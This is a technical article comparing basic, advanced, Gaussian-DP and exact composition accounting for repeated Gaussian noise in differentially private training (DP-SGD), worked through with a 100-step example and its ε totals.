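# Composing repeated Gaussian mechanisms in private machine learning: advanced, optimal, zero-concentrated and Rényi accounting compared

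## Why one training run can have several privacy budgets

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one person in the data. To train a machine learning model to this standard, engineers usually add random noise to the model's updates. Training takes hundreds or thousands of updates, and each noisy update reveals a little. A composition theorem combines the guarantees for the individual updates into one guarantee for the whole run. Engineers report this guarantee as two numbers, ε and δ, which they call the run's privacy budget. Smaller numbers mean a stronger guarantee.

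Different theorems can give very different values of ε for the same training run. For example, a run might have 100 updates, with noise whose standard deviation is ten times the largest shift that one person's record can cause. With δ fixed at 10⁻⁵, adding up the guarantees of the steps gives an ε of about 45. The best total that follows from the steps' own (ε, δ) pairs is about 29. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, a definition that keeps more information about each step, gives 5.3, and an exact calculation gives 4.4. The noise and the trained model are the same in all four cases. All four figures are correct upper bounds, because a run that satisfies differential privacy with ε = 4.4 also satisfies it with any larger ε.

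Published work shows gaps of this size too. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), which gave private training its standard form, considered 10,000 steps on random samples of 1% of the data. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the strongest general composition theorem then available gave ε ≈ 9.34, and the paper's own accounting method gave 1.26. Such a difference can decide whether a model counts as acceptably private. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that deep learning practitioners usually aim for ε of at most 10. The 100-step run stays within that limit under two of the four calculations and far exceeds it under the other two.

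### What ε and δ promise

A mechanism, in this field, is any randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases an output. Neighbouring datasets are two datasets that differ in one person's record. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

So one person's data can raise the probability of any event by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ.

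*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) explains the inequality as a limit on an attacker who sees the output and guesses which of the two datasets produced it. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a particular person was in the training data. The probability of correctly detecting a member is then at most e^ε times the probability of wrongly accusing a non-member, plus δ. For an attacker who tolerates one false accusation in a thousand, ε = 4.4 caps the detection rate at about 8%, and ε = 5.3 caps it at about 20%. At ε = 29, e^ε is around four trillion, so the cap is far above 100% and doesn't limit the attacker. The run's totals of 29 and 45 are therefore correct, but they guarantee almost no privacy.

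The allowance δ has to be very small. A mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen record out of n satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n, as Sarwate and colleagues point out, although it completely exposes someone every time. This is why the common advice, which Ponomareva and colleagues repeat, is to choose δ far below 1/n. Gaussian noise satisfies the definition with some finite ε for any δ above zero, so it does not fail in this all-or-nothing way.

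A mechanism therefore has many valid (ε, δ) pairs. Its privacy profile is the curve that gives the smallest δ for every ε, and a published pair is one point on that curve. Comparing ε values at different δ can be misleading. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹, which is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The four totals for the 100-step run are comparable because they have the same δ.

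They also use the same definition of neighbouring datasets. Two definitions are common. Under the add/remove convention, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. Under the replace convention, the datasets have equal size and one record takes a different value in each. Ponomareva and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sum of numbers between −1 and 1. Removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, whereas replacing −1 with +1 changes it by 2. At equal ε, a guarantee under the replace convention is therefore roughly twice as strong. A record may be one training example or everything that one user contributed, and here it is one training example.

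### One step of private training

The sensitivity of a quantity is the farthest that one person's record can move it. The Gaussian mechanism releases the quantity after adding independent, normally distributed noise to each of its coordinates. The noise multiplier σ is the standard deviation of that noise divided by the sensitivity, and privacy depends only on this ratio. If the sensitivity and the noise both double, neighbouring datasets are as hard to tell apart as before.

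Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains a model by computing a gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and moving the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. A single unusual example can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so the sensitivity has no limit. DP-SGD, the private version that Abadi and colleagues set out, imposes one. Each step runs as follows:

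1. Draw a random batch, including each training example independently with probability p.
2. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch separately, and clip it: if it is longer than a chosen bound C, shrink it to length C, and otherwise leave it alone.
3. Sum the clipped gradients.
4. Add normal noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the intended batch size, multiply by the learning rate, and subtract the result from the parameters.

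Under the add/remove convention, one example contributes at most C to the sum, so the sensitivity is C and the noise multiplier is σ. Under the replace convention, the old and new gradients can point in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 2C and the same noise is half as large relative to it. Papers use different notation for this. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, uses the replace convention but quotes the noise relative to C, so a σ of 10 in that paper is a noise multiplier of 5 here.

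The last item in the list needs no privacy analysis. The update uses the data only through the noisy sum, and no computation on a private output can weaken its guarantee. This property is called post-processing. It also covers the finished model, which is a function of all the noisy sums together.

Noise goes into every training step, even though only the final parameters matter to most users, because it is easy to bound the influence of one example within a single step. Abadi and colleagues considered adding noise once, at the end, but objected that nobody has, in general, a useful and tight bound on how far one example can move the final parameters of a neural network, and that noise scaled to the worst case would ruin the model. Adding noise at every step means that hundreds or thousands of privacy guarantees must be combined.

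### The privacy loss, and how δ follows from it

All the methods of combining them work, directly or indirectly, with one random quantity. Suppose the mechanism has produced an output y. Let P(y) be the probability density of that output under one dataset and Q(y) its density under the neighbour. The privacy loss is

Z = ln(P(y) / Q(y)), with y drawn from P.

A loss of zero means that the output is equally likely under both datasets. A large positive loss is strong evidence for the dataset that produced the output. A negative loss means that the noise happened to make the output more likely under the wrong dataset.

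For Gaussian noise, the loss is itself normally distributed, as Steinke (2022) shows in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*. When neighbouring datasets shift the released quantity by the full sensitivity, the loss has mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². For σ = 10, the mean is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so a typical step of the 100-step run reveals very little to an attacker. But a normally distributed loss has no upper limit, so no finite ε covers every possible output, and Gaussian noise therefore needs a δ above zero.

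The link between Z and the definition is exact. Fix ε. The smallest valid δ for a pair of output distributions is the largest value that P(S) − e^ε · Q(S) takes over all sets of outputs S. To make this difference as large as possible, put into S every output with P(y) > e^ε · Q(y), which are the outputs whose loss exceeds ε, and leave out the rest. An output with loss z then contributes P(y) − e^ε · Q(y), which equals P(y) · (1 − e^(ε−z)). Averaging over the outputs gives

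δ = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z))].

For a mechanism as a whole, δ is the largest such value over all pairs of neighbours, in either order.

An output whose loss exceeds ε counts more towards δ the larger the excess. One whose loss is ε + 0.1 contributes about 10% of its probability, and one whose loss is ε + 3 contributes about 95%. The total probability that the loss exceeds ε is therefore an upper bound on δ. People often explain δ as this probability, but Steinke, as well as Sarwate and colleagues, note that this is not the definition, because a mechanism can satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy even though its loss exceeds ε with probability greater than δ. An analyst who requires that probability to be at most δ reports a somewhat larger ε than necessary.

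### Adding up steps that depend on one another

If a mechanism releases several outputs with independent noise, their joint probability is a product, and taking the logarithm makes the total privacy loss the sum of the losses of the steps. Steinke calls this the key to understanding composition, and it explains why the totals for one run can differ so much. An analyst who knows the full distribution of each step's loss can work out the distribution of the sum and put it into the formula for δ. Replacing each step by a single pair (ε0, δ0) discards most of that distribution, so the analyst must assume the worst case about the missing information for each of the 100 steps.

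Each training step depends on the earlier ones, so the steps are not separate queries. The gradients at step 50 depend on the current parameters, which depend on the previous 49 noisy sums. This is called adaptive composition. Das and Mishra (2024), in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning*, describe the standard formal model as a game. A hidden bit, 0 or 1, stays fixed throughout. In each round, an adversary who has seen all earlier outputs picks two neighbouring datasets and a mechanism from an allowed family, then receives the mechanism's output on the dataset that the hidden bit selects. The composed guarantee limits how well the adversary can infer the bit from all the outputs together. The game allows more freedom than any real training loop, where the two candidate datasets never change.

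The theorems still hold under this freedom as long as the bound on each step holds whatever came before. Bok states this condition using a dominating pair, meaning two fixed distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as the step's outputs on any neighbouring datasets, for every possible value of the earlier outputs. Given such a pair for each step, an accountant (the procedure or program that computes the total) can treat the run as if the steps were independent draws from those pairs. Steinke's proof for two steps shows why. The two losses may depend on each other, but the second still satisfies its own bound conditional on any outcome of the first step, so the bounds combine as they would for independent steps.

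DP-SGD meets the condition because it clips each example's gradient. Whatever the current parameters are, no example contributes more than C to the next sum, and the noise has standard deviation σC. This argument requires the noise levels to be fixed before training starts. If an engineer changes them in response to how the run is going, bounding the total privacy loss requires additional theorems.

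### What a loose total costs

The choice of theorem does not affect what an attacker can learn from a given run, but a loose total is harmless only if nobody acts on it. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for private training, distinguishes two uses of accounting. An engineer can fix the noise and compute the resulting ε, in which case a loose method gives a weaker guarantee than the run provides. Or the engineer can fix a target ε and solve for the noise, in which case a loose method makes the model worse by adding more noise than the target requires. The paper therefore calls the gain from tighter analysis "free" utility, because the noise goes down while the algorithm and the formal guarantee stay the same.

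For the 100-step run, the exact calculation gives ε = 4.4 at a noise multiplier of 10. To certify the same ε, the engineer would need a multiplier of about 12 using zero-concentrated differential privacy with its simplest conversion, or about 90 by adding up the guarantees of the steps with δ split evenly among them. The run with a multiplier of 90 would be far more private than the target requires, but using nine times as much noise would reduce the model's accuracy.

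### The running example

The comparison of methods starts from this same run, with the following settings:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of steps, T | 100 |
| Sampling rate, p | 1 (every example takes part in every step) |
| Sensitivity of each step's sum | 1 |
| Noise multiplier, σ | 10 |
| Target δ | 10⁻⁵ |

Setting the sensitivity to 1 only fixes the units. Under the add/remove convention, this means setting C = 1, and the noise then has a standard deviation of 10 in each coordinate.

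Most real training runs use small random batches. This sampling improves privacy because a given person's example is absent from most steps, but it makes the analysis much harder. The output of a sampled step is a mixture of two cases, one with the person's example in the batch and one without, so the privacy loss is no longer normally distributed. In some settings, even the worst-case pair of distributions is not obvious. Without sampling, the worst case is that one person's example shifts each of the 100 sums by exactly 1. Every step then has the same normally distributed loss, so the total loss is also normal and has an exact formula that every other method can be compared with.

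## The exact total for repeated Gaussian noise

The exact formula for a run without sampling takes only a few lines of algebra.

### From one step to a hundred

Suppose one person's example shifts a step's sum by exactly 1, the most that clipping allows. The sum has one coordinate for every model parameter, but normal noise of equal size in every coordinate has the same distribution in every direction. An attacker who knows both candidate datasets can therefore subtract everyone else's contribution and ignore everything except the component along the shift. That component is a single number y, however many parameters the model has. It is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and has mean 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent.

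The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

ln(P(y) / Q(y)) = (y² − (y − 1)²) / (2σ²) = (2y − 1) / (2σ²).

If the example is present, y equals 1 + σg, where g is a draw from the standard normal distribution. Substituting this gives the privacy loss of one step:

Z = 1/(2σ²) + g/σ.

The loss is therefore normal, with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². Swapping the two neighbouring datasets gives the same distribution.

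The losses of successive steps add, so the total after T steps is T/(2σ²) plus the sum of T independent standard normal draws, each divided by σ. This total is normal with mean T/(2σ²) and variance T/σ². If μ = √T/σ, the mean is μ²/2 and the variance is μ², the same as for a single Gaussian release with noise multiplier 1/μ. The T steps are therefore exactly as private as that one release. Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, described composed Gaussian mechanisms this way, including those with different noise levels, and pointed out that this description cannot be derived from (ε, δ) guarantees alone.

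For the 100-step run with σ = 10, μ is 1. If an attacker averages the 100 outputs, the shift stays at 1 and the standard deviation of the noise falls from 10 to 1. The total loss has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The mean corresponds to ρ = 0.5 in zero-concentrated differential privacy.

### The exact profile

Putting a normal loss with mean μ²/2 and variance μ² into the general formula for δ gives

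δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that a Gaussian mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if δ is at least this large.

Both terms contain the probability of the same event, an output whose loss exceeds ε. The first probability, Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2), is computed under the dataset that produced the output. The second, Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2), is computed under the neighbouring dataset, where the log-ratio has mean −μ²/2 instead of +μ²/2. Differential privacy allows the first probability to be up to e^ε times the second even when δ = 0, so δ has to cover only the amount by which the first exceeds e^ε times the second.

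For the running example, μ = 1 and the formula becomes Φ(−ε + 0.5) − e^ε · Φ(−ε − 0.5). It gives these points on the privacy profile:

| ε | Smallest valid δ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4.38 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

At the target δ of 10⁻⁵, the exact total for 100 steps is therefore ε ≈ 4.38, about 13 times the single-step value of ε ≈ 0.34 at the same δ. The total is far below 100 times the single-step value because the random parts of the losses partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of T.

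Subtracting the term with e^ε lowers ε from about 4.76 to 4.38. At ε = 4.38, the loss exceeds ε with probability about 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, five times the target, and the subtraction removes about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ of that.

The convention for neighbouring datasets matters more. Under the replace convention, which doubles the sensitivity, μ is 2 and ε is about 10.

### Why the total is exact

No analysis can prove a smaller δ at the same ε if some pair of neighbours produces the full shift at every step, because with a smaller δ, the set of outputs whose loss exceeds ε would violate the definition's inequality for that pair. Steinke states that the guarantee is optimal only when such a worst-case pair exists. In DP-SGD, this means a training example whose gradient reaches the clipping bound at every step.

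Other pairs of neighbours are harder to tell apart. Balle and Wang show that δ increases with the size of the shift, so using the sensitivity in the formula covers every smaller shift. If no example reaches the clipping bound during training, 4.38 is still a valid total, but the actual protection is stronger.

The calculation still holds when steps are chosen adaptively, as long as the example's gradient has length 1 whatever happened in earlier steps. Each step's loss then has the same normal distribution regardless of those steps, so the losses are independent. The calculation is harder when the gradient's length depends on earlier steps.

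Suppose the gradient at one step has length s, between 0 and 1. Someone with the output of a full-shift step could multiply it by s and add fresh normal noise with standard deviation σ√(1 − s²). The result has mean 0 or s and standard deviation σ, like the output of the real step. The value of s can depend on all the earlier outputs, because this person has already constructed them. So anyone who has 100 independent full-shift outputs and knows the two candidate datasets could reproduce the adaptive run without being told which dataset is the real one. This is post-processing, so it cannot reveal more than the 100 outputs do.

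Dong, Roth and Su (2019) prove a general version of this result in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. If each mechanism's privacy bound holds whatever the earlier steps output, the total is the same as for independent steps, and in general no better total is possible.

### Gaussian differential privacy

Dong and colleagues also turned μ into a privacy definition of its own. For an attacker who is guessing between two neighbouring datasets, the trade-off function gives the lowest false-negative rate that any test can achieve at each false-positive rate α. If the task is to tell a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 from a draw with mean μ, both with variance 1, the best test sets a threshold and decides for mean μ whenever the draw exceeds it. Its trade-off function is

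G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if no test on any pair of neighbouring datasets has a lower false-negative rate than G_μ(α). Telling the datasets apart is then at least as hard as telling the two normal distributions apart. For a Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier σ, the smallest such μ is 1/σ. Dong and colleagues show that μ-GDP is equivalent to the whole exact profile, a formula they credit to Balle and Wang, so converting from μ to (ε, δ) loses nothing.

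The composition rule is that squares of μ add: steps with values μ₁, …, μ_T together satisfy μ-GDP with

μ = √(μ₁² + … + μ_T²).

For two steps, the rule is Pythagoras's theorem. The two outputs, each scaled so that its noise has variance 1, are the coordinates of a point in the plane. This point is centred at (0, 0) for one dataset and at (μ₁, μ₂) for the other. The noise is spread equally in every direction, so only the distance between the centres, √(μ₁² + μ₂²), affects how well an attacker can tell the datasets apart.

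As a rough guide, Dong and colleagues regard a μ of 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically not private, because at μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7%. At μ = 1, the value for the 100-step run, an attacker cannot get both rates below about 31%.

The trade-off function also limits detection more tightly than the pair (4.38, 10⁻⁵) does. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the exact curve limits detection to 1.8%, while the pair allows about 8%. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the limits are 39% and 99%, respectively. Gomez and colleagues found a similar gap in a DP-SGD run for image classification, where the exact curve limits detection to 61% at a false-positive rate of 10% and a single (ε, δ) pair would allow 99.95%. They argue that machine learning papers should report μ as their main privacy figure. *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR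 Hypotheses* (2026) cites them in describing Gaussian differential privacy as "becoming accepted as the state-of-the-art" framework, though Gomez and colleagues note that the field still mostly reports single (ε, δ) pairs.

### Unequal noise levels

The noise can vary between steps. Suppose an engineer plans 81 steps with a noise multiplier of 15, then 16 steps with a multiplier of 5 to make the final updates more precise. The early phase has μ = √81/15 = 0.6, and the late phase has μ = √16/5 = 0.8. The squares add to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the whole run has μ = 1 and is exactly as private as the running example, with ε ≈ 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The 16 late steps are about a sixth of the run but contribute 64% of the total μ².

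Privacy depends on the sum of 1/σ² over the steps, and the steps with little noise contribute most of that sum. Using the mean noise multiplier, about 13.4, for all 97 steps would wrongly give μ ≈ 0.74 and ε ≈ 3.1. This guarantee is stronger than the run can support when one example reaches the clipping bound at every step.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, give the same rule in a form that also allows the sensitivity to vary. If step i has sensitivity Δᵢ and noise with standard deviation σᵢ, the whole run is as private as one release of sensitivity 1 with noise

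σ* = (Σ Δᵢ²/σᵢ²)^(−1/2).

For both the two-phase run and the running example, σ* is 1.

### Choosing the noise

An engineer often starts from a target (ε, δ) and needs the smallest noise that meets it. The exact profile has no simple inverse, so Balle and Wang's analytic Gaussian mechanism evaluates Φ with standard software and uses binary search to find the σ at which δ(ε) equals the target δ. For one release with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives σ ≈ 3.73. To meet the same target over 100 steps, each step needs √100 = 10 times as much noise, a noise multiplier of about 37.3.

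Older work uses a formula instead. For a release of sensitivity 1, the classical calibration is

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

The formula's proof covers only ε and δ between 0 and 1. Within that range, the formula guarantees the required privacy but adds more noise than necessary. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ it gives σ ≈ 4.84, which is 1.7 times the necessary variance. Balle and Wang attribute the excess to two simplifications in the proof, which leaves out the subtracted term and then estimates the remaining probability with an approximate bound instead of calculating it.

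As ε approaches zero, the σ given by the classical formula grows without bound, but Balle and Wang show that σ = 1/(2δ) is enough even for ε = 0.

For large ε the formula fails more dangerously, by adding too little noise. Its σ is proportional to 1/ε, so μ grows in proportion to ε and the mean loss, μ²/2, grows with the square of ε. Eventually the mean loss exceeds ε, and then more than half of all outputs have a loss above ε. To avoid this, σ must be at least 1/√(2ε), a lower bound that Balle and Wang prove for nearly all practical values of δ.

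The exact profile shows that, at δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical formula gives too little noise once ε exceeds about 8.4. For ε = 10, it gives σ ≈ 0.48 instead of the necessary 0.50, and the actual δ is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the target. Zhao and colleagues found a dozen papers that had used this formula, or a similar one from 2006, at settings where the noise does not achieve the stated guarantee.

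For the running example, treated as a single release with σ = 1, the classical formula gives ε ≈ 4.84. This value is outside the range covered by the formula's proof, but the exact calculation confirms that it is a valid bound in this case.

In 2018 Balle and Wang described two ways to build an algorithm from many Gaussian steps, each with a drawback. Calibrating each step exactly and combining the resulting (ε0, δ0) pairs composes loosely. Rényi or zero-concentrated differential privacy composes more tightly but can't use the exact calibration. Balle and Wang hoped for a method with both strengths. For a run without sampling, the μ-GDP rule achieves this by adding the squares of μ over all the steps and converting to (ε, δ) only once, at the end. With sampling, the rule holds only approximately, through a central limit theorem.

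## Basic and advanced composition

The exact formula requires knowing that every step adds Gaussian noise, whereas the oldest composition theorems require only a single pair (ε0, δ0) for each step. These theorems hold for any mechanisms that satisfy those pairs, so an analyst can combine several releases without knowing how any of them works. This generality makes the bounds loose for repeated Gaussian noise. In the 100-step run, the theorems give a total ε between 33 and 50, while the exact value is 4.38.

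### Basic composition

Basic composition adds the parameters. If each of T steps satisfies (ε0, δ0)-differential privacy, the whole run satisfies (Tε0, Tδ0)-differential privacy. When δ0 is zero, this holds because no step's privacy loss exceeds ε0, so the sum of T losses never exceeds Tε0. The same argument covers adaptive steps.

In the running example, dividing the target δ of 10⁻⁵ among the 100 steps gives δ0 = 10⁻⁷. The exact profile of one step with σ = 10 then gives ε0 ≈ 0.447, and the theorem gives a total of ε ≈ 44.7. Multiplying the single-step value of 0.34 by 100 would be a mistake, because that value has a δ of 10⁻⁵ per step. The total of 34 would come with δ = 10⁻³, a hundred times the target.

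Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) point out in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that no theorem can improve on this sum without allowing a larger δ, because some mechanisms reach it exactly. Steinke gives an example with Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. Suppose each step releases a number with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε0, and one person's record raises every number by 1. A step's loss is exactly ε0 whenever its noise draw is positive, so if all T draws are positive, the total loss is exactly Tε0.

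Each draw is positive with probability 1/2, so over 100 steps this worst case has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻³⁰. Advanced composition uses the fact that a guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁵ can ignore such a rare event, while one with δ = 0 must cover it.

### Advanced composition

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (2010), proved that T adaptive steps, each satisfying (ε0, δ0)-differential privacy, together satisfy (ε, Tδ0 + δ′)-differential privacy for any δ′ above zero, with

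ε = Tε0(e^ε0 − 1) + ε0√(2T ln(1/δ′)).

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan needed the advanced composition theorem to analyse an algorithm that repeats the same private tasks many times. Earlier researchers had shown that ε can grow with √T instead of T over T steps, but only for specific mechanisms that all used the same database. The 2010 theorem covers arbitrary differentially private mechanisms, even if an adversary chooses a new database at every step.

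Later work reduced the first term. The refined theorem, which Steinke proves in full, is

ε = Tε0²/2 + ε0√(2T ln(1/δ′)).

In both versions, the first term (the mean term) bounds the mean of the total privacy loss, and the second (the deviation term) covers random deviations above that mean.

### How the proof works

**Setting aside rare failures.** A step that satisfies (ε0, δ0)-differential privacy can occasionally have a loss far above ε0. For example, a mechanism that publishes someone's raw record with probability δ0 has an infinite loss whenever it does so. The proof separates such failures from ordinary outputs. Let P and Q be the step's output distributions on two neighbouring datasets. Steinke shows that P is a mixture of a distribution P′, with weight 1 − δ0, and an arbitrary remainder, with weight δ0. Q splits in the same way into Q′ and a remainder, and the log ratio between P′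 and Q′ always lies between −ε0 and ε0.

The proof needs this mixture because a step's privacy loss can exceed ε0 with probability greater than δ0 even when the step satisfies (ε0, δ0)-differential privacy. Over T steps, the probability of drawing from a remainder at least once is at most Tδ0. The proof adds Tδ0 to the total δ instead of bounding the loss in those cases.

**Bounding the mean.** Every remaining loss Z lies between −ε0 and ε0. Since e^(−Z) is the ratio Q′(y)/P′(y), its average over outputs drawn from P′ is exactly 1. Positive losses therefore have to be balanced by negative ones. If every loss equalled ε0, the total would again be Tε0, but the average of e^(−Z) would be e^(−ε0), which is below 1.

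Under this condition, the mean loss is highest when the loss takes only the values ε0 and −ε0, with probability e^ε0/(1 + e^ε0) for the positive value. The mean is then ε0(e^ε0 − 1)/(e^ε0 + 1), which is slightly below ε0²/2. For ε0 = 0.461, the loss is positive 61% of the time and its mean is about 0.104.

Dwork and colleagues used a weaker bound on the mean, ε0(e^ε0 − 1), which is 0.27 in this case. A short proof of their bound starts by adding the mean loss for the same two distributions in the opposite order. This second mean is never negative, so the sum is still an upper bound. But when the distributions are close, the two means are almost equal, so the sum is roughly twice the original mean. Dwork and Rothblum later halved the bound, and Bun and Steinke reduced it further to ε0²/2 in *Concentrated Differential Privacy: Simplifications, Extensions, and Lower Bounds* (2016).

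The last step bounds the deviation using Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random quantities is likely to rise above its mean. Here, the total loss exceeds the mean term by more than s·ε0√T with probability at most e^(−s²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ′ gives s = √(2 ln(1/δ′)), which produces the deviation term. Azuma's inequality does not require independent losses, so it also covers adaptive steps.

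As in the exact calculation, the square root arises because the random parts of the losses partly cancel. The means do not cancel, so the mean term grows in proportion to T. This term contains ε0² instead of ε0, so it is small only when ε0 is small. For this reason, Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, state the √T growth only for T below 1/ε0², which is fewer than five steps when ε0 = 0.461.

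### The totals for the running example

Advanced composition divides the target δ between the steps' own failures, Tδ0, and the deviation of the total, δ′. An even split gives each of them 5 × 10⁻⁶. Each step then has δ0 = 5 × 10⁻⁸, for which the exact profile gives ε0 ≈ 0.461. The factor √(2T ln(1/δ′)) is about 49.4. The totals are:

| Method | ε0 | Mean term | Deviation term | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
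| Basic composition | 0.447 | – | – | 44.7 |
| Advanced composition, original | 0.461 | 27.0 | 22.8 | 49.8 |
| Advanced composition, refined | 0.461 | 10.6 | 22.8 | 33.4 |

The split of the target δ between the steps and δ′ has little effect, because ε0 and the deviation term depend on δ0 and δ′ only through their logarithms. Giving the steps 70% of the target δ lowers the refined total to about 33.2, and giving them only 10% raises it to about 35.9. Using the exact maximum of the mean, ε0(e^ε0 − 1)/(e^ε0 + 1), instead of ε0²/2 lowers the total by only about 0.2.

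The original theorem gives a larger total than simple addition because ε0 is too large and T is too small. As fractions of Tε0, the simple-addition total, its mean term is e^ε0 − 1, or 0.59, and its deviation term is √(2 ln(1/δ′)/T), or 0.49, so they sum to more than 1. The refined theorem reduces the mean term to 0.23, which brings the sum down to 0.72.

The original theorem's bound improves relative to basic composition as the number of steps grows, because the deviation term shrinks relative to Tε0. At 200 steps with the same noise, the original theorem gives a total ε of about 91, and basic composition gives about 92. But if ε0 is above ln 2 (about 0.69), the mean term alone exceeds Tε0, so the original theorem gives a looser bound than basic composition for any number of steps.

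The original theorem performs much better when each step is more private. Certifying ε = 4.38 for 100 steps requires a noise multiplier of about 55 with the original theorem, about 52 with the refined theorem, and 90 with basic composition. The two versions of advanced composition give nearly the same result because the mean term is small at these noise levels.

As a rule of thumb, Smith (2025, *Lecture 10*) recommends advanced composition when T is greater than ln(1/δ). For very small ε0, the advanced formula gives a smaller total than basic composition only when T is above 2 ln(1/δ′), which is about 24 steps here. Neither method always gives the smaller total, so Steinke states the combined theorem as the minimum of the two. That version also allows steps with different ε values, replacing Tε0 with their sum and Tε0² with the sum of their squares.

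### Paying twice for the same tail

Even the refined total is more than seven times the exact one. Most of the excess comes from allowing for unlikely losses twice, once within each step and once for the whole run.

The privacy loss of one Gaussian step has a standard deviation of 1/σ, or 0.1. To satisfy the pair with δ0 = 5 × 10⁻⁸, ε0 has to reach far into the tail of this distribution, to about 4.6 standard deviations. This factor grows roughly as √(2 ln(1/δ0)). Advanced composition then treats ε0 as the typical size of a step's loss, although losses that large are extremely rare. To cover the tail of the total, it multiplies by √(2 ln(1/δ′)), which is about 4.9. The deviation term is therefore

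(√T/σ) × 4.6 × 4.9 ≈ 22.8,

where √T/σ = 1 is the standard deviation of the total loss. A direct calculation needs only one such factor, because the individual losses do not need separate limits if their sum has one.

The mean term has the same problem. Smith calculates that when σ is set to √(2 ln(1/δ0))/ε0, a standard choice, the mean loss of a Gaussian step is ε0²/(4 ln(1/δ0)). The general bound of ε0²/2 is larger by a factor of 2 ln(1/δ0). In the running example, which uses the exact ε0, the theorem allows for a total mean of 10.6, about 21 times the true mean of 0.5.

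Bun and Steinke use repeated Gaussian noise to show that advanced composition can overestimate ε. It gives an ε of order √T · ln(1/δ)/σ, although the correct order is √(T ln(1/δ))/σ. Kairouz and colleagues find the same excess when they calculate the noise needed for a target ε and δ. The required variance contains two logarithmic factors if they start from each step's (ε, δ) pair, but only one if they analyse the Gaussian noise directly.

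Unlike Gaussian noise, Laplace noise strictly bounds the privacy loss of each step, so ε0 needs no allowance for a tail and the whole target δ is available for δ′. For a single number of sensitivity 1, Laplace noise with the same standard deviation of 10 satisfies ε0 ≈ 0.141 with δ0 = 0. Over 100 steps, the refined theorem gives a total ε of about 7.8, compared with 33.4 for Gaussian noise of equal variance. Kairouz and colleagues conclude that there is nothing special about Gaussian noise under composition.

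That conclusion applies to releases of single numbers. In model training, each step releases a vector with one coordinate per parameter. Laplace noise must scale with the sum of the absolute changes in all the coordinates, while Gaussian noise scales with the length of the clipped gradient. For a large model, the sum can be far greater than the length.

An (ε, δ) pair discards information about the step it describes. A Gaussian step with σ = 10 limits the gap between an attacker's detection rate and false-positive rate to about 4 percentage points, but the step's pair (0.461, 5 × 10⁻⁸) allows a gap of about 23 points. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a theorem that uses a limit on this gap alongside the pair for each step, which gives tighter totals.

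### Why √T growth is unavoidable

No proof can reduce the growth rate below √T. Murtagh and Vadhan (2016), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, note that growth of order √(T ln(1/δ)) is necessary even for randomised response, in which people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully only slightly more often than not.

Steinke proves a lower bound on error that applies to every private mechanism, whatever noise it uses. Suppose a dataset contains n people, each with T yes-or-no attributes, and a mechanism estimates the average of every attribute. If the mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with δ at most 1/(100n), and T is at least 200(e^ε − 1)²n, then on some dataset its root-mean-square error per answer is at least

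√T / (16n(e^ε − 1)),

or 1/10 if that is smaller.

The proof measures how strongly the mechanism's answers correlate with each person's record. Accurate answers to many questions must correlate with the records, so the sum of these correlations over all n people must be large. Privacy requires that replacing any one person's record with a stranger's leave the distribution of answers almost unchanged. Answers computed without a person's record have no correlation with it on average, so each person's correlation must be small. With too little noise, the two requirements contradict each other. Steinke adds that these correlations correspond to realistic attacks that use published averages to work out who was in the data.

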